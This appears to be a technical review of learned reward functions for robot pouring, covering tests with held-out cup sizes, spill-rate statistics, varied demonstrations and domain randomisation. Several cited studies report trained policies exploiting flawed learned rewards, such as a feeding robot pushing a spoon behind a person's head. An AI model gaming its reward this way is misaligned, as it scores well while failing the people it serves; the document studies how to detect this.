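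Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the error involved a relevant input. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted which trajectory was better about as well as the absolute distance did. The policy learned to push the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the signed distance is lower still. A pouring reward could go wrong in the same way. If every demonstration stops when the cup is 60% full, a reward that rises with the amount of liquid fits them all, and a robot maximising it would pour past 60%.

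A second Feeding experiment comes closer to an actual spill. When the learned reward function had no information about the food, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. With that information, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, and the learned reward did much better in this set of runs than in the table. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The robot could therefore do the task without seeing the food, but only if the reward used to train it took the food into account.

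Test accuracy predicted these results poorly. As the Reacher dataset grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 93.9% to 96.2% to 96.6%, while the trained policy's true reward went from −13.3 to −11.9 to −42.7. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards using EPIC, a method that ignores harmless differences such as scale. In one comparison, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that the trained policies visited, both networks were much farther from the true reward, and the larger one was farther than the smaller (0.707 against 0.598).

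When the researchers penalised the policy for leaving the training data, it performed even worse. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets were roughly in line with the true one. Tien and colleagues think this is because the true reward is simple and depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

### Later evidence

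McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that a reward can work for the policy that trained alongside it and fail for a new one. They also learned rewards from comparisons of clips. In HalfCheetah, when the original policy trained for eight million steps instead of one million while the reward was being learned, it ran better, but new policies trained from scratch on the frozen reward ran worse. After the longer training, most of the compared clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that this left the reward function with too little data on the progression from bad running to good, which a new policy has to go through. Pouring demonstrations are all good pours, so the same risk seems likely for pouring, although maximum-entropy IRL adds the robot's own practice pours to the data.

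In a simpler task, an agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the data did little to constrain how the reward networks scored it, and some networks rated parts of it very highly. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the scores of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging helps when the networks make errors in different places, so it would not help if all five had learned to reward pouring 300 mL into every cup.

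*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the red and blue cups. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for the picking task, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. The learned reward ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but 54%, close to chance, when the researchers swapped them. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%. A score that far below 50% means the reward function relied mostly on colour.

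Swapping colours reduced accuracy less in some other tasks. With numerical inputs instead of images, accuracy on pushing fell only from 100% to 98.7%. Hwang and colleagues also gave the learner a written reason for each choice ("the cube is larger"). With reasons and two tasks to learn from, their better method ranked 82% of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly, and policies trained on its rewards succeeded more often. But size identified the right cube in this task, and the robot did not have to adjust its movement to an object of a new size, as it does when it pours into a new cup.

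### Signs in a pouring robot

The learned reward alone is not enough to detect these failures, because it stays high while the robot exploits it. Testing for them requires a scale under the receiving cup and a tray that catches and weighs whatever misses it.

The clearest sign is a learned reward that rises during practice while more liquid spills into the tray. If the learned reward falls as spillage rises, the reward function is ranking the pours correctly and the problem has another cause.

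Another sign is that the learned reward gives clean and spilled pours similar scores with a new cup, but very different scores with the cup used in the demonstrations. The reward may then hardly change, however long the robot practises.

Errors may also grow as the cup's size gets further from the demonstrated size. Under the volume reward, the robot spills 100 mL when filling a 200 mL cup, twice as much as with a 250 mL cup. It spills nothing when filling a 750 mL jug but leaves it 40% full instead of 60%, so a test that only weighs spills would miss this error. If the errors correlate more strongly with the cup's colour or handle than with its size, a spurious cue is the more likely cause.

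This last pattern does not prove that the reward is at fault, because a robot that repeats its old 300 mL pour makes the same errors however its reward function scores them.

### Testing the reward with new cups

A test has to separate the reward from the policy and from the robot's vision. One that does so, roughly in order of what to prepare and run, is:

1. Keep several cup sizes out of training, both inside and outside the demonstrated range. If the demonstrations used cups from 250 to 500 mL, the held-out cups might hold 150, 375 and 750 mL. Vary rim width and capacity separately, and mix the colours.
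2. Record clean and bad pours into each held-out cup, label them by weight, and score them with the frozen reward.
3. Train a fresh policy on the frozen reward with the held-out cup, tracking both the learned reward and the measured spillage.
4. Train another fresh policy for just as long, with the same observations, on a reward computed from measured spillage and fill fraction.
5. Run the old policy unchanged on the same cups.

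Testing cup sizes between those demonstrated shows whether the reward interpolates, and testing sizes outside that range shows how far it extends. Both tests are needed even if the robot pours well with the demonstrated cups. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, proved that a learned reward can give near-optimal behaviour in one setting and arbitrarily poor behaviour in another. They also compared many randomly chosen rewards across pairs of settings. The correlation between a reward's performance in the two settings averaged 0.44 for a wheeled robot, 0.48 for a simulated car and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks.

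Scoring labelled pours takes little compute because it involves no training. Twenty clean and 20 bad pours into one cup give 400 pairs of one clean and one bad pour, and random scores would rank about half of them correctly. Both pours in a pair should use the same cup, since a constant difference in score between cups is harmless. The bad pours should include some that a flawed reward might score highly, such as a cup filled to the brim, a trickle down the outside and a robot that never pours. But Tien and colleagues' results show that a reward can pass this test and still train a bad policy.

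That is why the fresh policy is needed. It should train for longer than the policy used to learn the reward, and several runs from different random starts are better than one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a test of this kind on rewards corrected with human feedback. Longer training improved the new policy in a pandemic simulation but made it worse in a glucose-monitoring task.

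The policy trained on measurements shows whether the task is possible with this arm, cup and amount of practice. *ManipScope* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses a similar control for robots that follow instructions. Ten robot policies chose the right object under every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes. An agent running on GPT-6 did so in 88% of the same scenes, so the instructions did not cause the failures.

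Running the old policy gives the baseline that a new policy trained on the learned reward has to beat. On the most distant reaching goals tested by Szot and colleagues, a policy trained from scratch on AIRL's reward did no better than AIRL's old policy.

### Reading the results

The pattern across these tests points to one of the three kinds of failure.

| Labelled pours | Fresh policy, learned reward | Fresh policy, measured reward | Old policy | Likely fault |
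|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly | Clean | Clean | Spills | Policy: the old one does not suit the new cup |
| Ranked wrongly | Spills | Clean | Either | Reward |
| Ranked correctly | Spills | Clean | Either | Reward, or too little practice on it |
| Either | Spills | Spills, but clean when given the true cup size and liquid level | Either | Perception |
| Either | Spills | Spills even with the true values | Either | Policy: too little practice, or a pour the arm cannot make |

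The third row is ambiguous, but scoring both fresh policies' pours with the learned reward usually resolves it. If the spilling policy scores higher, the reward is wrong in a region that the labelled pours didn't cover, as in Tien and colleagues' main tasks. If the clean policy scores higher, the robot failed to find behaviour that scores highly under its own reward function. That happened in HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, where the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward and the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. Training the policy for longer might have closed the gap, although a reward that is nearly flat over most pours can cause the same result.

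A strong test for perception errors is to replace the robot's estimates with the true values. *FOCI Policy* (2026), a method that learns a task from one demonstration, did this with object positions and orientations in simulation. On nine tasks with small, symmetrical or partly hidden objects, average success rose from 7.8% to 78.1%, so about three quarters of the failures came from misjudging an object's position or orientation.

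A reward function that uses camera images needs a similar check, such as scoring the labelled pours again with dyed water. Several faults can occur together, and fixing one then changes the pattern, so the tests have to start again.

### How many pours are enough

Twenty clean pours in a row look convincing but prove little. If a robot spills with probability p on each pour, independently of the others, its chance of n clean pours is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

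(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a robot makes 20 pours without a spill, its spill rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1 pours, which means 299 pours without a spill. A test that allows one spill needs 473 pours.

A robot needs a true spill rate well below 1% to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, its chance of completing 299 pours without a spill is only 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. At the pace of López Guevara and colleagues' real pours, the test takes about nine hours.

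Those 299 pours cover one cup size. Spread over five sizes, they leave about 60 for each, and 60 clean pours with one size still allow a spill rate of nearly 5% for that size. The pours also need varied starting positions and fill levels, because repeating one easy pour 299 times only shows that the robot can repeat it. The result applies only to the policy tested, and a policy from another training run on the same reward may behave differently, as McKinney and colleagues' new policies did.

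Comparing two policies takes fewer pours if their spill rates differ widely. If one policy never spills in 20 pours, the other has to spill at least five times in 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

The acceptable spill rate depends on the liquid and on how often the robot pours. A rate of 1% may be fine for watering plants, but a robot that serves fifty cups of coffee a day would spill hot coffee every other day at that rate.

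### Benchmarks that vary object size

Current benchmarks test size changes for policies, mostly with solid objects, and not for learned rewards. COLOSSEUM, a set of simulated tasks, separately changes the size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it, which in pouring would be the source cup and the receiving cup. *BridgeVLA++* (2026), named after the robot policy it introduces, reports these average success rates for three policies:

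| Policy | Original objects | Handled object resized | Receiving object resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 68.8% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| BridgeVLA | 73.1% | 69.3% | 61.7% |
| BridgeVLA++ | 68.5% | 71.5% | 62.0% |

In COLOSSEUM, resizing the receiving object lowered success by 6 to 16 percentage points. This suggests that cup size could affect pouring, but not every task has a version with a resized receiving object, so the averages being compared may cover different tasks.

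Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *FOCI Policy* reports results on six COLOSSEUM tasks, each learned from one demonstration. Average success fell from 58.9% to 35.1% when the handled object changed size, and to 50.2% when only its colour changed. With the size change, success at putting money in a safe fell from 36% to zero, while success at taking meat to a grill stayed at 100%.

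A change of size can even make a task easier. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies on 28 tasks, with 200 attempts for each task and type of change. Resizing the handled object had a neutral or positive effect, often because it made the object larger. A larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. A pouring test that used only larger receiving cups could likewise overstate how well a robot copes with new cup sizes. The benchmark includes a task called "pour pot", but its simulator handles only rigid bodies, so the task involves no liquid.

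Success rates can also hide spills if the benchmark only checks the end result. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with collisions by reporting a "hard success rate", which counts a run only if the robot finishes the task without shifting another object by more than 1 cm, tilting it noticeably or pressing hard on the furniture. A pouring benchmark could likewise report how often the robot filled the cup to the right level and how often it did so without spilling.

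There is still little evidence from real pours. In *FOCI Policy*'s tests on a physical robot, the policy completed 8 of 15 liquid pours, compared with 1 of 15 for a replay of the demonstration. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's success rate is about 27% to 79%. *FOCI Policy* also shows the robot pouring with a white ceramic cup after a demonstration with a yellow plastic one. This changes the cup's appearance and material but isn't a controlled test of its size.

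## What more varied demonstrations achieve

The obvious fix for a robot that has seen only one cup is to show it more cups. Demonstrations with two cup sizes are enough to distinguish a reward based on the volume poured from one based on the fraction of the cup filled, provided nothing else changes with the size. Most of the evidence on varied demonstrations comes from robots that copy the demonstrated actions, so it concerns policies rather than learned rewards. The few tests with learned rewards did not vary cup size.

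### Separating size from everything else

Varied demonstrations have to include cups whose size doesn't correlate with other features, such as colour or a handle. They also have to cover the cup sizes the robot will encounter in use.

A few planned demonstrations can break the correlations between cup properties that someone has thought to vary. Suppose the amount to pour may depend on a cup's size, its colour and whether it has a handle. If each property has two options and adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the rule has four unknowns, a base amount and one adjustment per property. Four cups are enough to determine them: a large red one with a handle, a large blue one without, a small red one without and a small blue one with. Large cups are red as often as small ones are, and every other pair of properties is balanced in the same way. If the properties interact, for example if a handle matters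 only on large cups, the demonstrations need to cover all eight combinations.

A camera image contains far more properties than anyone can list, so the number of different cups matters too. Suppose each cup gets one of two colours at random, whatever its size. The chance that colour predicts size perfectly across n cups is 2 · (1/2)ⁿ, or one in eight for four cups and one in 128 for eight. Among 100 such properties, about twelve would predict size perfectly with four cups, fewer than one with eight, and practically none with sixteen. Fifty more pours into the same four cups would not rule out any of the twelve.

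Choosing cups at random does not separate size from the properties that accompany it in real kitchens. Large mugs usually have handles, so someone has to deliberately find a large cup without one. Weak correlations also persist longer than perfect ones as demonstrations become more varied, and the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' study exploited a very weak one.

### More demonstrations or more cups

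*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) compared the two on a real robot arm. People used a hand-held gripper to pick up a drinks bottle, pour into a mug and set the bottle on a coaster. They did this about 120 times with each of 32 bottle-and-mug pairs, all in one room. The researchers used behavioural cloning to train 21 policies on different portions of these recordings, then tested each policy five times with each of eight unseen pairs. Testers, who did not know which policy was running, scored each of the three steps out of three, for a maximum of nine points.

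| Bottle-and-mug pairs | About 120 demonstrations in total | About 240 in total | About 470 in total | About 120 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | – | – | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | – | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 8.5 |

Spreading about 470 demonstrations over 32 pairs instead of four raised the score from 6.4 to 8.3. With only 120 demonstrations, the same spread left fewer than four per pair and the score fell, although Lin and colleagues consider results from so little data unreliable. About fifteen demonstrations per pair were enough to get most of the benefit of 32 pairs.

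The shortfall from a perfect score roughly follows a power law in the number of pairs. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the last column gives an exponent of about −0.7, so each doubling of the number of pairs removes nearly 40% of the remaining shortfall. The score therefore rises quickly at first, but the last few points require many more pairs. For a second task, placing a computer mouse on a pad, the researchers predicted that reaching 99% of the maximum score would take 1,191 different objects, each in its own room, but they did not test this.

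Adding demonstrations without adding objects soon stopped helping. In a separate experiment with 64 pairs in 16 rooms, a policy trained on 200 demonstrations scored 6.9 and one trained on 6,400 scored 6.5.

Lin and colleagues also varied the room while keeping the same bottle and mug, and the score rose from 1.3 with one training room to 8.6 with 32. They recommend varying both together, using a new bottle and mug in each new room and recording about 50 demonstrations of each pair. A policy trained this way on 32 pairs succeeded in 85% of its attempts with unseen pairs in eight new rooms, though the rate was only 40% in one of them. Under this plan, each mug always appears against the same background. That would be a serious flaw with two mugs but matters much less with 32, because few features of a room are likely to correlate with mug size across so many pairs.

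The benefit of varied demonstrations also depended on pretraining the vision network. Policies whose network had already learned from a large collection of images reached 90% of the maximum score, compared with 3% when the same network started from scratch.

The main limitation of the tests as evidence about spills is that the bottle cap stayed on, so no water flowed. A pour earned full marks if the mouth of the bottle ended up completely inside the mug, so the experiment measured aim. A policy that would have overfilled a small mug could still have scored nine out of nine. The bottles and mugs also changed in colour, size and height all at once, so the results do not show how much of the difficulty came from the size of the mug.

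### Several changes at once

In *Learning to Pour*, Huang and Sun (2017) varied the source cup, the receiving cup and the material separately. Three people made 1,138 pours with six source cups, ten receiving cups, and water, beans or ice. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, learned to set the rotation speed from the current tilt and the force on the source cup. Its other inputs were the height and diameter of both cups, the density of the material and the force reading from the end of the demonstrated pour. That final reading specified how much to leave in the source cup, so the network did not have to calculate how much to pour.

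Huang and Sun left some cups or materials out of training and then generated pours for them in simulation, with a second network supplying the force readings. They compared the generated motions with human ones using dynamic time warping, which aligns motions that run at different speeds and measures the remaining distance between them. They counted a test as a success if the generated pours looked about as close to the human pours as the human pours were to each other. They judged this by eye from histograms and did not measure spilling.

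The network worked when only one of the source cup, receiving cup or material was new. It also worked, though less clearly, when the receiving cup and one of the other two were new. It failed when the source cup and material were both new, whether or not the receiving cup was new too.

The pattern makes physical sense because the source cup and the material together determine when the flow starts and how fast it is, while the receiving cup has little effect on the rotation once the amount is fixed. But the harder tests also used less training data, because holding out a cup and a material removes every pour that used either. Only eight test pours combined three new elements. The failures could be due to the combination of new elements, the smaller training set or both.

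Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *One-Shot Domain-Adaptive Imitation Learning via Progressive Learning*, tested pouring on a real robot arm, with lentils, rice and couscous in place of liquid. They trained a policy on 80 demonstrations, eight for each of ten combinations of container and grain. The policy used camera images and the receiving container's capacity, which the researchers supplied as a number. A pour succeeded if at least 90% of the grain went in without spilling or, when the container was too small to hold it all, if the robot filled at least 90% of the capacity.

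For each new situation, a person gave one more demonstration. An image-translation network then edited the images from the old demonstrations to look like the new scene, for example by turning a white goblet into a black cup. The policy trained further on the edited images, paired with their original actions.

| What was new | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
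| Grain | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Receiving container | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Overall, successes rose from 7 in 24 to 19 in 24, far more than chance would explain, but the container result alone is not statistically significant. It also provides little evidence about size, because the new container was a big black cup and the training set already included a big jar. The cup's colour was probably less familiar than its size. Repainting is consistent with this, since it changes what the robot sees but not the demonstrated tilts, so it can fix a perception failure but cannot teach the robot to pour a different amount.

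A big cup is also an easier test than a small one. Among the containers used in training, the jar was the only one the robot filled in all ten attempts, compared with six to eight for the goblet, the plate and the small cup. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the width of the opening. They did not test the robot on a small container that had been left out of training.

### Object variety in recent work

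Recent studies of tasks other than pouring mostly confirm that training on more objects helps. *DexRepNet++* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train robot hands to grasp in simulation, and success on unseen objects kept rising as the number of training objects grew from 20 to 900. *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026) divided a fixed total of 44 demonstrations of grasping and opening among four, seven or eleven objects. Both methods tested did better with more objects, so the benefit did not come from extra data.

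The choice of training objects can matter as much as their number. The policies in *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) scored about 85 out of 100 with 16 kinds of object and 50 demonstrations of each. The researchers then trained 20 policies on different random sets of eight objects. The policies generalised better when the set contained more distinct groups of shapes and a similar number of objects from each. By that standard, a few tall glasses, a few wide bowls and a few small cups would make a better training set for pouring than eight nearly identical mugs.

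Some kinds of variety may not help at all. *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (2025) generates demonstrations that differ in the object's position, shape and size, but deliberately leaves out small differences in how the robot moves. It cites evidence that slightly different grips or speeds do not necessarily improve a policy and can slow its training.

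Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, found that training tasks need to call for different solutions. They improved a large pretrained policy through practice on many tasks at once. One method copied the robot's successful attempts. Others learned a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually lead to. With enough varied tasks, every method improved on tasks outside the training set, including tasks with other types of object, but the methods with a critic improved much more. For pouring, this suggests that training on ten cups that all need the same tilt would help less than training on three that need different tilts. Variety may also help a robot more if it learns to judge its actions than if it only copies successful ones, although the critic here learned from a reward provided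 with each task, not from demonstrations.

*EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of recordings that people made from their own point of view, includes a controlled study of putting a cup on a saucer, with 16 people and 16 scenes. For a fixed amount of data, more scenes gave the most reliable improvement. The study measured how closely predicted actions matched recorded human ones, without running a robot. Lin and colleagues found this measure untrustworthy for new objects. In their pouring task, the prediction error rose when they increased the number of training pairs to 16, even though the robot's score improved.

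How a policy represents objects affects how much variety it needs in its demonstrations. *FUNCanon* (2025) aligns objects according to their function before the policy acts, so the policy receives more similar inputs for containers of different shapes. In 50 real trials with unfamiliar objects, it succeeded 90% and 88% of the time on two versions of a pick-and-pour task, compared with 54% to 76% for two other methods.

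### Demonstrations of related tasks

Someone who cannot demonstrate pouring with many cups may still have recordings of related tasks. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) use such recordings to learn a reward. Their method, MPG, starts with 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and about 200 of each related task. The robot can practise the target task but not the related ones.

The first part of the reward is a discriminator d trained across tasks. It receives a complete demonstration and a single state-action pair, and estimates whether an expert at the same task would have produced that pair. During training, the correct answer is yes when the demonstration and the pair come from the same task, and no when they come from different tasks or when the pair comes from the robot's own practice. The discriminator can therefore use tasks with plenty of data to learn what counts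 as matching a demonstration, then apply what it learned to the target task.

The second part is a distance p, which estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest demonstrated one. Training pushes p up on all the states the robot visits, subject to two constraints:

p(s) = 0 for demonstrated states, and p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ for every step the robot takes.

Here ζ is the penalty for one step, set to 0.001. If the robot once got from some state to a demonstrated one in 50 steps, p cannot exceed 0.05 at the starting state, and a shorter route would lower the limit. Raising p as far as these limits allow makes it settle at ζ times the number of steps in the shortest known route.

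The full reward is

R = d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)],

with λ = 100, so moving one step closer to the demonstrations earns 0.1. This addresses the ridge problem, because the robot gets a useful signal even in states where the discriminator gives a uniformly low score. The distance term has almost the same form as potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. It can guide the robot back to the demonstrations, but the judgement of what counts as a good pour has to come mainly from the discriminator and the demonstrated states themselves.

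Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks, including a maze, block stacking, opening a drawer and pulling a lever. It succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average, compared with 35.9% for GAIL and 26.1% for a version of AIRL trained on all the tasks. The next best method, a cloned policy that also used the related tasks, averaged 40.7%. Liu and Zhang conclude that inferring a reliable reward from so few demonstrations is harder than learning a policy directly. Nearly all the methods, including MPG, also started from a cloned policy and kept a cloning term in their training, so the learned reward does not explain all of MPG's success.

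More target-task demonstrations and more related tasks both helped up to a point. On the door-lock task, performance improved as target demonstrations increased from five to 25. In block stacking, it improved as related tasks increased from two to four, then levelled off between four and eight. For lever pulling, more related tasks made almost no difference. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the method had a smaller advantage, scoring 85% against an average of 70% for three simpler methods on five tasks.

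DVD trains a similar discriminator across tasks but freezes it before the robot starts to practise. It averaged 14.6%, one of the weaker results in the comparison, and Liu and Zhang say that the policy exploited the frozen reward. Varied demonstrations alone therefore did not make the reward safe to maximise. MPG avoids this by continuing to correct its reward during practice, but that reward cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch. The robot would have to learn the reward and the policy together for each new cup.

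These tests mainly varied the positions of the objects, the table and the arm, and included some distracting objects of different shapes. A change in cup size would be harder for the distance term to handle. No action turns a 250 mL cup into a 500 mL one, so if all the demonstrations used the larger cup, the robot cannot get from a state with the smaller cup to a demonstrated state. Nothing then stops p from rising to its maximum at every step of every pour into the small cup, which leaves no difference in p between steps.

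MPG might be able to handle unfamiliar cup sizes because it adds a practice state to the demonstrated ones when its discriminator is confident enough that the state looks expert. If the discriminator had learned from related tasks that a 60% full container is a good result whatever its size, MPG could add a well-filled small cup and measure distance to that state too. Related tasks would help most if they included containers of many sizes, but Liu and Zhang did not test this.

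### Choosing demonstrations when each one is costly

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which demonstrations a teacher should give to someone learning a reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each piece of feedback indicates that one trajectory is at least as good as another, which rules out all the weights that would rank them the other way.

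Even unlimited feedback in a single environment can provably leave the reward weights undetermined, as it does with one size of cup. This happens whenever a second environment allows trajectories to differ in a way that the first does not.

Their method, HSCOT, therefore chooses environments before it chooses feedback. It first lists every distinct constraint on the weights that any feedback in any training environment could provide. It picks the environment that offers the most constraints, then keeps adding whichever environment contributes the most new ones until the list is covered. It then selects individual demonstrations or other feedback in the same greedy way. Given a cupboard of ten similar mugs and one espresso cup, HSCOT would probably choose one mug and then the espresso cup.

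The researchers tested HSCOT on two kinds of small grid, plain ones and ones with lava to avoid. Each experiment used 50 layouts and kept ten for testing. In the unseen layouts, rewards learned from the selected feedback led to optimal behaviour on the plain grids and nearly optimal behaviour on the lava grids. Rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback fell clearly short of optimal. With demonstrations alone, HSCOT used fewer layouts than random choice, averaging 4.3 against 5.2 on the plain grids and 5.5 against 7.1 on the lava grids, but its advantage came more from using better layouts than from using fewer.

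The best type of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. When the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback in one grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one shows that the expert's choice is at least as good as every alternative at each step. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of trajectories did better, because they can also rank two bad trajectories. For pouring, the teacher could first give a few demonstrations with well-chosen cups, then answer questions that clean demonstrations leave open, such as whether a half-empty cup is better than one filled to the brim.

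Emergency stops were generally the least informative type of feedback, but on the lava grids they were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons, because the simulated people pressed stop just before the agent entered the lava. A stop just before a cup overflows would be informative for the same reason.

Larian and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the true reward and exactly how every training environment behaves. Someone teaching a robot to pour knows what a good pour looks like but may not know which features the learner uses or how each cup will spill. They therefore can't follow the method exactly, but the order in which it chooses environments still makes sense. Each new cup should differ from the earlier ones in a way that could change the pour, and repeats should wait until the important differences are covered. Lin and colleagues' result with fifteen demonstrations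 per pair shows that some repeats are still necessary when a policy also has to learn the motion.

### Cups outside the demonstrated range

The strongest objection to relying on variety is that demonstrations with cups in one range provide little information about cups outside it. None of the experiments above refutes it. Lin and colleagues trained on ordinary bottles and mugs and tested on other ordinary ones. Larian and colleagues justify their method by assuming that training and test environments come from the same distribution, and Korniak and colleagues call generalisation to arbitrary tasks unrealistic.

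Even under the most favourable assumption, that the right amount is a straight-line function of capacity, the error grows outside the range. Suppose a person makes n pours that scatter around the right amount with a standard deviation of 10 mL. The standard error of the predicted amount for a cup of capacity C is

10 · √(1/n + (C − C̄)²/S),

where C̄ is the average capacity of the demonstrated cups and S is the sum of the squared differences from it. The table shows the result for eight pours, divided in three ways.

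| Cups used for the eight pours | Error for a 375 mL cup | Error for a 60 mL cup |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sizes, evenly spaced from 250 to 500 mL | 3.5 mL | 14.1 mL |
| Four pours at 250 mL and four at 500 mL | 3.5 mL | 9.6 mL |
| Four pours at 60 mL and four at 500 mL | 3.9 mL | 5.0 mL |

An error of 14 mL hardly matters in a 375 mL cup, but it is large for the espresso cup, where the right amount is only 36 mL. Demonstrating more cup sizes within the same range does little to reduce this error. Moving the demonstrations to the ends of the range helps more, and extending the range to include the espresso cup helps most. It is also worth including at least one cup from the middle of the range, because two sizes cannot confirm that the relationship is a straight line. The formula is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

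A cup's volume can be outside the demonstrated range even when the proportions that matter for the pour are within it. An espresso cup with a 60 mm rim, filled from a jug with a 50 mm rim, has the same rim ratio (1.2) as a bowl with a 96 mm rim filled from a jug with an 80 mm rim. If the robot receives ratios, demonstrations with the bowl carry some information about the espresso cup. But ratios, like Brandl and colleagues' scaled motions, do not correct for the stream's reach.

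A household also has a limited set of cups, and someone can measure the smallest and largest before recording demonstrations. A robot that can measure capacity and rim width could request a new demonstration whenever a cup falls outside the range its demonstrations covered. If real cups at the extremes are hard to find, they can be simulated, as long as the simulated liquid behaves enough like real liquid.

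## Practice on new cups in randomised simulation and on the real robot

In simulation, a robot can practise with thousands of cups of any size without spilling real liquid. The standard method is *domain randomisation*, in which the program draws the properties of the objects and the scene at random from chosen ranges before each attempt, so the robot seldom meets the same scene twice.

The visual version of the method addressed a different problem, that simulated pictures don't look like real ones. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that with enough variety in the simulated pictures, a network would treat the real world as one more variation. They trained networks to locate a geometric block on a table from a single image. For every training image, the program chose new textures and lighting, moved the camera within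 a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box and added up to ten distracting objects. On 480 real webcam images, the networks located the blocks to within 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. This was accurate enough to grasp objects in clutter, but over cup B, where the stream passes 27 mm from the rim, a 1.5 cm error would use up more than half of the margin.

### The procedure for pouring

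Applied to pouring, domain randomisation works as follows:

1. List the properties that may differ between the simulator and the kitchen, or between one cup and the next.
2. Choose a range for each property.
3. Draw a value from every range and build a scene with those values.
4. Let the current policy pour in that scene.
5. Score the pour with the reward function.
6. After a batch of pours, update the policy to raise its average score, then go back to step 3.

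The ranges in this table are invented, but they show how differently the properties affect the pour.

| Property | Example range | What changes in the right pour |
|---|---|---|
| Height of receiving cup | 50 to 120 mm | Amount, height of the lip |
| Diameter of receiving cup | 50 to 100 mm | Amount, aim |
| Wall thickness | 1 to 6 mm | Amount, aim |
| Fill level of source cup | 50% to 95% | Tilt at which the flow starts |
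| Viscosity | 1 to 100 times that of water | Timing |
| Colour and texture of cups | Any | Nothing |
| Camera position | Up to 5 cm from its usual place | Nothing |

Wall thickness is easy to overlook because a side camera shows only the outside of the cup. A cup 80 mm wide on the outside and 100 mm deep on the inside holds 454 mL if its walls are 2 mm thick, but only 363 mL if they are 6 mm thick.

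In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(τ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ) and τ produced by π in scene ξ.

Here ξ is one complete set of scene properties, p(ξ) is the distribution over the chosen ranges, τ is the resulting pour and R is the reward function. E is the average over the random draws.

### Choosing the ranges

The randomisation ranges should include the real values without extending far beyond them. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), the usual first step is to build a simulator close to the real setup and calibrate it, so that the randomised versions cover real variation.

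Researchers can also use measurements to set some of the ranges for randomisation. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) trains a simulated robot to grasp mugs. Each attempt uses a mug from a varied set, placed anywhere in a 20 by 20 cm area with its handle turned up to 45 degrees either way. The simulation also adds random errors to the mug's estimated position and orientation. The researchers set the size of these errors by running their estimator on 100 scenes where they knew the true values. For pouring, researchers could similarly measure every cup in the cupboard and test how accurately the robot estimates their sizes from its camera images.

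*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes several other methods, which adjust the ranges during training. Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges as the policy improves, and OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. SimOpt shifts the ranges until simulated motions match real ones. DrEureka uses a language model to propose both the ranges and the reward function, and its results match those of human-designed setups. He and Xu find that the choice of ranges is still largely empirical, and they leave open whether language models should make such choices where safety is at stake.

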